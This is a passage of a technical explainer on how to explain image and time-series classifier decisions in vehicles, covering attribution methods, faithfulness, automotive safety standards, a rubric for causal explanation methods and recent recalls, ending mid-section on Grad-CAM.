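# Explaining image and time-series classifier decisions in vehicles and other safety-critical systems

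## What classifiers decide in a vehicle, and why their reasons matter

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into a fixed list of classes. Vehicles use classifiers to identify traffic signs in camera pictures, detect a failing sensor from its readings, and flag messages on the vehicle's internal network that an attacker may have sent. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with up to millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers using labelled examples. An engineer can print out all of these numbers and still not know why the classifier labelled a picture of a 30 sign "speed limit 80". Explaining the decision means finding out what in the input led to it and how the classifier used that information.

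People want explanations of a classifier's decisions for different purposes. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications, mentions developers, who need to find and fix malfunctions; users, whose trust should roughly match the vehicle's abilities; and regulators and assurance companies, who have to assess due diligence and liability after an accident.

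### Images and time series

In symbols, a classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns $K$ numbers, one for each class:

$$f(x) = (f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots, f_K(x))$$

These are the class scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Neural networks usually finish by applying the softmax function, which replaces each $f_k$ by $e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$ so that the scores are positive and add up to 1. Softmax does not guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, although people read the scores as probabilities.

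A classifier receives an image as a block of numbers with three dimensions: height, width and colour. A crop of a traffic sign 64 pixels high and 64 wide, with red, green and blue values at each pixel, contains 12,288 numbers. Hardly any of them means much alone, because the sign is represented by how they are arranged.

A time series is a table with one row per time step and one column per signal. A classifier that looks for faults in wheel-speed sensors might take the speeds of the four wheels plus the brake pressure, sampled 100 times a second for two seconds, which makes 200 rows by 5 columns, or 1,000 numbers. When a sensor drops out, its reading falls to zero while the other three wheel speeds stay at 60 km/h. The reading also falls to zero when a wheel locks on ice, but the drop is a little less abrupt and the brakes are on. The classifier therefore has to combine the shape of one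 signal with the values of the others at that moment.

That is much harder to see in a plot than a stop sign is in a photograph. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* that people understand a picture or a text at once but need expert knowledge or extra tools to read a signal. Judging an explanation by eye is already doubtful for images, and it is therefore even less reliable for signals.

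Road cameras capture whole scenes rather than cropped signs, so an object detector has to find the objects first. It draws boxes on the image and gives each box its own class scores. Because it classifies every box, one can ask why a box was labelled "pedestrian" rather than "cyclist". It is harder to explain why the detector drew no box around a pedestrian, because someone first has to recover the low-scoring candidate boxes it discarded. Some driving systems use a single network all the way from camera to planned path. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider errors easier to trace where perception, planning and control are separate modules.

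### The vehicle's message bus

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that control functions such as the brakes or the engine. They exchange messages over the Controller Area Network (CAN), which Bosch released in 1986, partly to reduce wiring. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of CAN security research, describes how the network works. The ECUs share one pair of wires. Each message carries an identifier and some data, and every ECU on the bus can read it. If two ECUs start sending at once, the message with the lower identifier goes through. An identifier typically belongs to one ECU, but the message contains no proof of who sent it. *Security and Interpretability in Automotive Systems* (Thakur, 2022) explains that an attacker on the bus can therefore impersonate an ECU by sending messages under its identifier. *GUARD-CAN* (2025) proposes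 a detector for such attacks and uses data that includes flooding the bus with traffic, injecting arbitrary messages, replaying recorded ones, and spoofing chosen identifiers and values. A detector receives CAN traffic as a time series of identifiers, arrival times and data bytes, and its classes may be as simple as "normal" and "attack".

Switching to a newer bus would probably not remove the need for these detectors. Serag and colleagues traced CAN's weaknesses to their root causes and found that most are inherent to any single shared channel, or to vehicles in general, and also affect other buses (they examined three). They also think CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests.

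### Why test accuracy is not enough

Developers commonly judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. Because accuracy is an average, rare situations barely affect it. If 5 of 10,000 test images show a police officer directing traffic by hand, a classifier that gets only those five wrong has an accuracy of 99.95%. If the test set didn't include those five images, its accuracy would be 100%.

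In November 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These failures may not have begun in a classifier, since later software can mishandle a scene that the classifier read correctly. Small disturbances can also cause classifiers to make errors. Rojat and colleagues cite an experiment in which a white sticker on the red part of a stop sign led classifiers to misread it, and they argue that high accuracy cannot ensure good behaviour when such disturbances occur on real roads.

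A classifier can also reach the right answer from the wrong cue. If nearly every stop sign in the training pictures stands beside a white line on the road, the classifier may come to depend on the line. It will then do well on test pictures from the same streets, which have the same lines, and fail where the paint has worn away. Such a cue is usually called a shortcut, and accuracy on that test set cannot reveal it. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that high accuracy alone is not enough to justify trust in a driving model, and that the reasons behind its predictions must also be logical.

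It also matters which errors the classifier makes. A missed hazard and a false alarm do quite different harm, but accuracy counts each as one error.

Missed hazards are at issue in a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), on crashes in which the system did not warn the driver in time that its cameras' view was impaired, and either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation concerns ordinary conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. It began in October 2024 after a pedestrian's death and now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. It has not yet led to a recall.

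Hyundai had the opposite problem, and in May 2026 it recalled more than 421,000 vehicles because front-camera software could apply the brakes too early. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* cites 376 reports about the system, four of them describing crashes in which a car following closely hit the Hyundai from behind. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* quotes the company's description of the software logic as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes. A system that brakes on weaker evidence will catch more real hazards but also brake more often when there is no hazard. Because real hazards are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even when the false alarm rate is low. Thakur has the same concern about attack detection on the message bus, where a false alarm may frighten the driver into reacting wrongly,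 and repeated false alarms teach people to ignore the warning.

Counting errors does not show what to repair, either. Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, recalled more than 6,000 of them in 2026 because they might brake for slow or stationary objects in the next lane. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that the radar software was failing to save its settings and fell back on a default that placed the radar further to the left than it really was. Someone who knew only the symptom might have blamed a poorly trained classifier and collected more training data, which would not have fixed the fault.

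### What an explanation can be about

The most common form of explanation is an attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the classifier's output. An attribution for an image, displayed in colour over the picture, is called a saliency map. If a classifier only adds up weighted inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, each input's contribution is the product $w_ix_i$, provided that zero means "nothing there". A neural network's output is harder to divide because its inputs work in combination. For example, a red rim may matter a lot around a white middle and not at all around a blue one. Every attribution method therefore needs a rule for dividing the output among the inputs, and two methods with different rules can produce different maps for the same decision.

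An attribution normally explains one decision. That the red rim raised the score in this frame does not establish that the classifier relies on red rims in general. Likewise, brake pressure may be the model's most useful signal on average but not for the particular alarm that someone has to explain. Researchers call explanations of single decisions local and explanations of the whole model global. Kuznietsov and colleagues add a third kind between them, for groups of inputs, which would suit a question such as how the classifier handles pictures taken at night.

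Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied to a classifier that was not built to provide explanations. Industrial driving systems often add a saliency method to a finished perception network, according to *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025). A built-in explanation comes from the quantities the classifier uses to decide. If a short list of rules classifies wheel-speed faults, the rule that fired is the explanation.

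Kuznietsov and colleagues regard built-in ("ante-hoc") explanations as generally more trustworthy and easier to verify, though fewer kinds of system allow them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) are more cautious, arguing that a claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" still needs checking. Their example is attention, the weights that set how strongly some networks draw on each part of an input. Researchers had treated these weights as showing the model's reasoning until later experiments cast doubt on this. The two positions are compatible. When a person can follow the whole computation, as with the short list of rules, there is little room for the explanation to differ from how the decision was made. There is more room when the readable component is only one piece of a large network, because the rest of the network can use that component's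 output in ways the explanation doesn't show.

Jacovi and Goldberg seek faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the classifier computes. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted parts of an input with the parts that people marked as important, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, or by asking people whether the explanation looks right. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as relative to a user's knowledge and biases, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive the user about how the model works.

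None of that measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanation system highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions than before, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning. Asking experts whether an explanation is faithful does not help, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

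Most people will accept a saliency map that highlights the pedestrian in a driving scene, so even a plausible map needs to be checked. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* cites research in which Grad-CAM, a popular method for making saliency maps, sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving system had never used. It is also a mistake to dismiss a map because it looks wrong. If a map for "pedestrian" highlights the kerb, the method may have failed, or the classifier may really depend on kerbs, which would be very useful to know. It therefore makes sense to require a model's reasons to be logical only once there is evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

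Such evidence is always indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which addresses the same problem in systems that produce text, describes existing tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every test and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation might be faithful enough for one task or range of inputs but not for another.

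Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a classifier's output may not explain why an incident happened. In April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, citing NHTSA's letter on the recall, reports that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the vehicle but still let it drive into standing water on faster roads. Even an accurate saliency map for "water" might not have helped explain the incident, because the failure lay in what the system did after recognising the water.

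Kuznietsov and colleagues similarly warn against confusing the importance of a feature with actual causality. Finding the cause of an event such as a collision requires a model of the whole chain from sensor to brakes, and a way to determine what would have happened if one link had been different. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) attempts this for failures in two driving simulators. It starts from a formal theory of what it means for one thing to have caused another on a particular occasion. Exact answers soon require too much computation as the number of inputs grows, so the paper develops a faster algorithm for finding the factors necessary for the failure.

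### The order of work

An explanation should start with a narrow question. "Why did the classifier report a sensor fault at this moment and not a locked wheel?" can be answered from the classifier and the recorded signals. "Why did the car brake?" may involve five components, and the classifier may not be the cause. The choice of method then depends on the question. An attribution can show which part of the signal raised the fault score, but finding out what change would have led to a different class requires another tool.

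The next step is to test the explanation against the classifier before anyone relies on it. If the attribution picks out a dip in the left front wheel's speed, engineers can replace the dip with normal readings and see whether the fault score falls. If the score hardly changes, the explanation may be wrong or the replacement may have been a bad one, and they need to revisit the choice of method. The step after that, which justifies the effort, is to act on the result by replacing the sensor, retraining the classifier, restricting where the vehicle may drive, or leaving everything alone because the alarm was correct.

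## Settling what the explanation must show

Different people may need different explanations of the same alarm. Suppose a classifier reports a fault in the left front wheel-speed sensor and the car switches off its stability control. The developer wants to know which part of the signal raised the alarm, and whether a wheel locking on ice would have raised it too. The driver wants to know whether it is safe to drive to a garage. A plot of the signal coloured by attribution would help the developer, but the driver would not understand it.

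### Who is asking

Developers can use rough answers because they can check them. If an attribution suggests that a traffic-sign classifier relies on the pole, they can paint out the pole in a hundred test pictures and see whether the class changes. If the lead is wrong, they lose an afternoon. They also need the help. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) that after a failed test, it is harder to see how to repair a learned model than ordinary software. Still, an explanation method isn't always necessary. In one of their examples, the developers look through the misclassified images, notice that pictures taken in bright sunlight fail more often, and collect more of them.

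A safety assessor decides whether the evidence for a system's safety is good enough. A single saliency map, however clear, proves little because the assessment must cover every sign the car will meet. The assessor needs a claim about a stated range of inputs, the test behind the claim, the number of times the test failed, and some reason to think the explanations are faithful.

An operator who watches intrusion alarms from a fleet of vehicles may have a minute for each one. A useful explanation briefly states which message identifier is involved, when the problem started, how the traffic differs from normal, and what to do next. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. Several complained that researchers pay too little attention to how much time and effort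 people spend on an explanation. Specialists such as doctors usually want an explanation only in particular cases.

The explanation a driver can use depends on how much of the driving the car does. At automation level 3, as Kuznietsov and colleagues describe, the person at the wheel may do something else while the car drives but must be ready to take over. In the few seconds available for taking over, a message such as "camera blinded, take the wheel" helps more than any explanation of how the classifier reached its decision. At levels 4 and 5 nobody has to take over, and an explanation can mainly help passengers judge what the car is capable of. Many of the experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed doubted that explanation methods make users trust a system, because the method is another black box to users who don't understand it.

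A collision investigator asks whether the classifier's error led to a particular crash, and what would have happened if the classifier had been right. An attribution for the last frame before impact answers only a small part of this, and the recorded data limit how much more anyone can find out.

It helps to write these differences down before choosing a method. An ISO/IEC technical specification on explainability (2025) gives a vocabulary for this, with properties such as the audience's expertise and the explanation's scope, completeness and depth.

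### What the standards require

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which means protection against hazards from malfunctions. Engineers identify dangerous situations and rate the risk of each. They then apply prescribed methods to avoid design errors and keep the probability of random hardware failures below a limit. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that the standard was not written with learned models in mind. A classifier can fail in a way that hardly fits this scheme, for example by reading a sunlit 30 sign as an 80 when nothing in the car is broken.

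ISO 21448 covers that kind of failure. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. According to Fresz and colleagues, the standard also recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software, in effect searching for shortcuts, to show that decisions depend on relevant data and not on artefacts, and a project can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion in its tests.

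ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. Its central idea for explanation is a cause-and-effect chain. A triggering condition, such as low sun, activates a fault or weakness in the AI component, the component makes an error, and the error spreads through the system. Its clause on safety analysis requires engineers to look for such faults, weaknesses and errors.

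Saliency maps have a much smaller place. In ISO's 2024 draft, "Attention or saliency maps" is one short entry among the training measures in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. The entries next to it cover interpretable latent features (internal quantities that a person can read) and verifying feature selection. The main text is not very prescriptive either. ISO explains that AI varies too widely and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product or the process, so the text focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

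*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the document to a stop-sign detector. One requirement is that the detector correctly finds a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. That requirement can be stated without mentioning explanations, but the developers also have to report the detector's known weaknesses, and the part of the input space where each one appears, to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. A list of missed frames is not enough for that. Someone has to find out what the missed frames have in common, and an explanation can help them do so.

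The most detailed guidance on the argument itself is AMLAS, a method Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York. It is not a standard, and it covers only the machine-learning component, from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. It produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The process generates a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the AMLAS process.

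AMLAS always calls for performance and robustness requirements. Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a component, but they count it as a safety requirement only where the developer can link it clearly to a safety outcome. "The classifier shall be explainable" would therefore fail, while "The operator shall be able to tell a sensor fault from a locked wheel within ten seconds" might pass if a wrong choice by the operator could hurt someone.

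To check such a requirement, they suggest putting the component into its application and having experts evaluate its explanations. Their example is a DeepMind system for eye disease that divides a retinal scan into labelled regions and then makes a diagnosis. The developers could test whether clinicians can interpret the labelled scan without seeing the diagnosis. This is a good test of whether people can read the explanation, but a safety case that needs faithfulness requires another test.

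### A rubric for matching methods to requirements

None of these documents tells an engineer which explanation method to use. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) try to work this out from the text of the standards. They start with a mismatch between ISO/PAS 8800, which describes a chain of causes, and SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input features and returns a ranked list. A ranked list does not show what causes what, and computing it better will not change that.

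The team derived 19 criteria from the three standards and AMLAS and assigned them to seven stages in the life of a driving system. They then scored six classes of method. A method gets 2 points for each criterion its type of output can satisfy, 1 for each it can partly satisfy, and 0 for the rest, regardless of the quality of the output. For example, one criterion for hazard identification requires a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A structural causal model, which is a directed graph with equations for how changing one variable changes others, gets 2. A counterfactual gets 1, because it implies one path at a time without guaranteeing its direction, and SHAP gets 0.

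Of the six classes, only structural causal models and causal tracing count as causal. The others are SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactuals, and "chain-of-causation" traces. Some driving models generate these traces along with their output, and each trace briefly states an action, its target and the reason for it.

The theory behind the scores is Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which sorts questions into three rungs. The lowest rung covers association, such as how often the detector misses signs in fog, written $P(\text{miss} \mid \text{fog})$. The middle rung covers intervention, such as how often the detector would miss signs if someone added fog and changed nothing else, which Pearl writes as $P(\text{miss} \mid do(\text{fog}))$. The top rung covers counterfactual questions about a particular case, such as whether the detector would have found this sign this morning without fog. Data that are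 enough to answer a question on one rung are not in general enough to answer one on a higher rung.

Some invented numbers show why. Let a detector miss 4% of signs in clear daylight and 8% in daylight fog, 20% in clear dawn light and 24% in dawn fog. Fog then adds 4 percentage points whatever the light. But fog is commoner at dawn, so let 80% of the foggy recordings come from dawn and only 10% of the clear ones. The overall miss rates are

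$$0.2 \times 8\% + 0.8 \times 24\% = 20.8\% \ \text{(fog)}, \qquad 0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 5.6\% \ \text{(clear)}.$$

In the recordings, fog appears to add 15.2 points, nearly four times its real effect, and most of the difference comes from the light. An engineer who trusted the raw comparison would spend the budget on fog, even though the detector's main problem is dawn light.

To compare methods at a given stage, Priyadershi and colleagues add up each method's points. They take the best total among the causal methods, subtract the best total among the rest, and divide by the maximum possible, which is twice the number of criteria. Hazard identification has four criteria and so a maximum of 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best other method, the counterfactual, scores 3:

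$$\frac{8-3}{8} = 62.5\%$$

They judge a causal method necessary when this gap is at least 30%. Three stages qualify.

| Stage | Criteria | Best causal method | Best other method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | +62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Data management | 3 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | +50% |
| Model development | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −50% |
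| Verification | 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | +50% |

SHAP provides a sufficient type of explanation for the safety requirements and verification stages, and Grad-CAM does so only for verification. The team checked two earlier surveys of the field, one by Kuznietsov and colleagues, and found no use of structural causal models or causal tracing at any stage. If the rubric is right, engineers lack the methods they need at three of the seven stages.

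### How much rests on the word "causal"

The verdicts depend heavily on how one reads the standards. Where a standard requires causal evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues take it to mean evidence on Pearl's upper two rungs. An engineer could also read it in the everyday sense, as a well-reasoned account of why something went wrong, perhaps based on tests, logs and expert judgement. The team is open about its interpretation and concedes that others would favour causal methods less. Still, when a criterion requires a directed graph, the method that outputs one will predictably get full marks.

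The team's robustness check does not address this problem, because it tests the scores and not the criteria, where most of the interpretation happened. When the team lowered individual scores by one step, all three verdicts held, though the gap for data management fell to 33%, just above the threshold. Lowering two scores would bring it down to 17%. The team describes five of the 19 criteria as its own formalisations of what the clauses imply, including two of the three for data management. Without those two, the data management gap is still 50%, but it consists of one point on one criterion.

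The strongest verdict also has less direct support in the text than its score of 62.5% suggests. The criterion of a directed causal path takes its wording from ISO/PAS 8800, whose introduction places hazard analysis and risk analysis outside the document's scope and assigns them to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. AMLAS likewise takes the hazards as given. The chain of causes in ISO/PAS 8800 is for analysing the AI system once the hazards have been identified. It may well help in finding hazards too, however, and two of the other three criteria at this stage cite ISO 21448.

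Priyadershi and colleagues call the 30% threshold conservative because, they say, a stage with four criteria needs two full swings from 0 to 2 to reach it. Two full swings would be 4 points out of 8, or 50%, but 3 points are enough to reach 30%. This error doesn't affect which stages qualify, because the same three qualify at any positive threshold up to 50%.

The team members all work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the driving systems that generate reason traces, and they scored the methods themselves. These traces fall short at all three stages in question, so the results do not look like advertising. The self-scoring is a more serious weakness than the affiliation. The team proposes to have two or three outsiders score the whole grid blind and promises to downgrade any contested verdict.

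### The pilot on 1,996 clips

Priyadershi and colleagues stress that passing the rubric is necessary but not sufficient, because a causal graph would get full marks for having arrows even if they were in the wrong places. They agree that a causal model can mislead, and say that checking its content is the main unsolved problem. Their trial supports this.

The study tested one NVIDIA model, which plans a path and gives a reason for it, on 1,996 real driving clips. It altered the clips in seven ways (brightness, darkness, image noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor), at several strengths, and measured how far the planned path moved. Including the unaltered clips, this produced 79,840 rows of data. The study then fitted a structural causal model to the data ten times, each time on a different split of the clips.

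The fitted model contained a causal path to the moved trajectory from only three of the seven alterations: brightness, darkness and noise. A looser statistical test added fog, but not motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. A plain comparison of altered and unaltered clips, however, showed an effect for all seven, so an engineer who relied on the graph alone would have wrongly ruled out rain as a hazard. The team attributes the missing paths to the statistical test, which had trouble with small effects in columns that were mostly zeros.

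SHAP did moderately well on silent failures, even though the rubric rules it out. These are cases in which the endpoint of the path moved by more than a metre while the stated reason stayed the same. SHAP placed the actual alteration among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases. In one of the cases it missed, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal in an over-bright image, and the path moved by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's anomaly signal pointed to a symptom further down the chain. The team also tested whether a learned model could identify the root cause from such downstream signals. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% achieved by always guessing the most common answer.

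However, the team applied SHAP to a separate model that predicted how far the path would move, rather than directly to a driving system. This model accounted for only about 12% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.119$), so even attributions that are perfectly faithful to it may reveal little about the car.

The plain comparison between clips with and without fog measures the effect of an intervention, because Priyadershi and colleagues added the fog themselves to clips they also ran without it. It therefore belongs on the middle rung of Pearl's causal ladder, and it doesn't require a causal graph. They class it as correlational and useful for screening, which gives it too little credit.

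The same holds for a classifier. If an engineer masks a stop sign in an image, reruns the classifier and sees the score fall, the engineer has learned that the masking caused the fall. This is causal knowledge about the classifier but not yet about the road, because an artificial change, such as added fog, may differ from the real condition, and nobody has shown what the rest of the car would have done with the lower score. Attribution methods that change the input have the same strength and limit. The rubric's division into causal and non-causal methods hides this, because the test for every method is whether it can describe the whole chain from condition to hazard.

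For a developer who wants to know what the classifier responds to, a controlled perturbation is often the best evidence available, and a fitted causal graph may be worse. The investigator cannot rerun the crash, so has more reason to use an explicit causal model, but also more need to check its arrows. From the rubric, I would keep the practice of checking whether a method produces the right type of output before judging how good that output is, but I would put much less weight on the percentages.

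### What a certifier can do with an explanation

In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed experts who had worked with explanation methods, certification or both. Most were lukewarm about the methods, though they reported successes in using them to find errors and biases during development. Some expected explanations to play a minor part in certification, because they thought performance thresholds work better or that the methods cannot become robust enough. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, wanted explanations included as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost none believed that explainability could be measured properly, at least without user studies.

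Interviewees often chose methods because they were easy to install, and many used SHAP while doubting its reliability. They also said that some methods gave different results when run again, and that there was too little research on particular types of data, including time series. The 15 interviewees were all in or from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own networks, so the balance of opinion may not hold elsewhere.

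Two of the interviewees said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct, because they assume that it describes the product. This is a concern for anyone who plans to put a saliency map in a safety case, since an explanation method may describe the classifier wrongly even when nobody cheats. Cheating is also possible. Fresz and colleagues cite research in which people produced almost arbitrary explanations with established methods. Either the manufacturer has to vouch for the explanation, which is hardly possible with current methods, or the certifier has to learn enough to examine how the manufacturer produced it.

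This fits awkwardly with the rubric. A manufacturer could submit a causal graph of the right type for hazard identification that omits rain and motion blur, and a certifier following usual practice might accept it. Kuznietsov and colleagues call explainable AI an essential tool for meeting the requirements of safe and trustworthy driving. The interviews support that view for development, but they suggest that in certification an explanation should carry little weight until it comes with a faithfulness test that the certifier can repeat.

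Aviation authorities have started with easier cases. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a review of assurance methods, describes a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as the agency's first usable guidance for "Level 1" machine learning, in which the system assists a human. Explanations can be more useful there because someone is present to read them and overrule the system. An emergency braking system acts before anyone could read an explanation, so explanations of its decisions are useful only before the system is released or after the event.

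The EU AI Act sets transparency duties for high-risk systems, but Article 2(2), as adopted in 2024, lifts most of these duties for AI in vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules. (Type approval is the official clearance of a vehicle model before sale.) The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the type-approval regulations, so a duty to explain a car's classifier would come through vehicle law. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so manufacturers should check the current wording of Article 2(2).

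### Writing the requirement down

No regulator or standard prescribes the explanation, so the project has to specify it. For the stop-sign detector, the concern might be the white-line shortcut, which can make it miss signs. This concern ties the explanation to a safety outcome, as AMLAS requires, and the shortcut is the kind of artefact ISO 21448 recommends looking for. The requirement could then read: in test frames with a stop sign within 80 metres, replacing the sign with plausible background shall remove the detection in at least 98% of frames, and replacing the white line shall leave the detection in place in at least 98%.

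The 98% figure is only an illustration, and the project would have to justify its own from the harm a missed sign can do. The replacement background also needs care, since a clumsy patch may disturb the detector for reasons unrelated to the sign. But an assessor can rerun this test, and a developer whose detector fails it knows what to work on. The evidence also has a clear use, because if a car later runs a stop sign, the result will help an investigator decide whether to suspect the white line.

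## Finding which parts of an image drove the decision

An engineer can test whether a stop-sign detector depends on a white line only after someone has thought of the line. Attribution methods help find features to test because they score every part of the image, including parts nobody had suspected.

Some of these methods use the network's weights and intermediate results, which the developer has. Others use only the scores the network gives to altered pictures, so an assessor or investigator can apply them to a supplier's closed software.

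A small invented example makes it easier to compare them. Take a picture of a speed limit sign and the classifier's score for "speed limit 30", and divide the picture into four regions: A holds the digits, B the red rim, C some sky and D the pole. The score is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b$$

where $a$ is 1 if region A is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and $b$ does the same for B. The whole picture scores 0.9 and a blank one 0.1. C and D contribute nothing, so a good attribution should give A 0.5, B 0.3, and C and D zero.

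### Methods that use the network's internals

The oldest of these methods, from 2013, is the plain gradient. It measures how much the score for class $c$ would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The software runs the picture forward through the network once, then works backwards from the score to calculate the slopes for all pixels together. The saliency map usually shows the size of each slope but not its sign.

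But a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ set brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and that A's contribution reaches its full 0.5 at half brightness and then stays there. At full brightness, the slope for A is zero, while the slope for B is still 0.3. The gradient therefore ranks the rim first and gives the digits zero importance, although hiding the digits would lower the classifier's score by more than half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates the same failure with a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. Confident classifiers are prone to this failure because softmax flattens scores close to 1.

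In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found another weakness of gradient maps. The maps show fine detail but look nearly identical for different classes, so they don't help explain why a classifier read a sign as 80 and not 30.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat spots. The method starts from a baseline picture $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", often a black image, and brightens it step by step until it becomes the real picture $x$. At each step it computes the gradient. It then averages the gradients and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount that pixel changed:

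$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the dimmer example, the slope for A is 1 during the first half of the brightening and 0 during the second, so A gets 0.5. B gets 0.3. The total, 0.8, equals the difference between the real picture's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It can be used to check the arithmetic, because a total of 0.7 would mean that the steps were too coarse. They report needing 20 to 300 gradient computations per picture. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) gives the resulting error as within 5%.

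The choice of baseline causes most of the difficulty. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline a black pixel always gets zero, however much the classifier depends on it. The digits on a speed limit sign are black, so the method would give A's whole 0.5 to the white paint around them, and a reader could easily conclude that the classifier ignores the number. A grey or blurred baseline avoids this error but introduces other assumptions. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* called the choice an open research question, and it makes sense to compute the map with two or three baselines and see what changes.

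Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. For example, two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same attributions. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies a certain set of these axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove uniqueness for different sets of axioms. This matters little to a practitioner, because the axioms constrain how the method divides the score once someone has picked a baseline, and the method can satisfy all of them with a bad baseline.

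Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which turn the picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map responds to some pattern, perhaps a curved red edge, and records where in the picture the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps $H^k$ from the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$, before softmax, with respect to every cell. The average gradient over a map's $Z$ cells becomes that map's weight:

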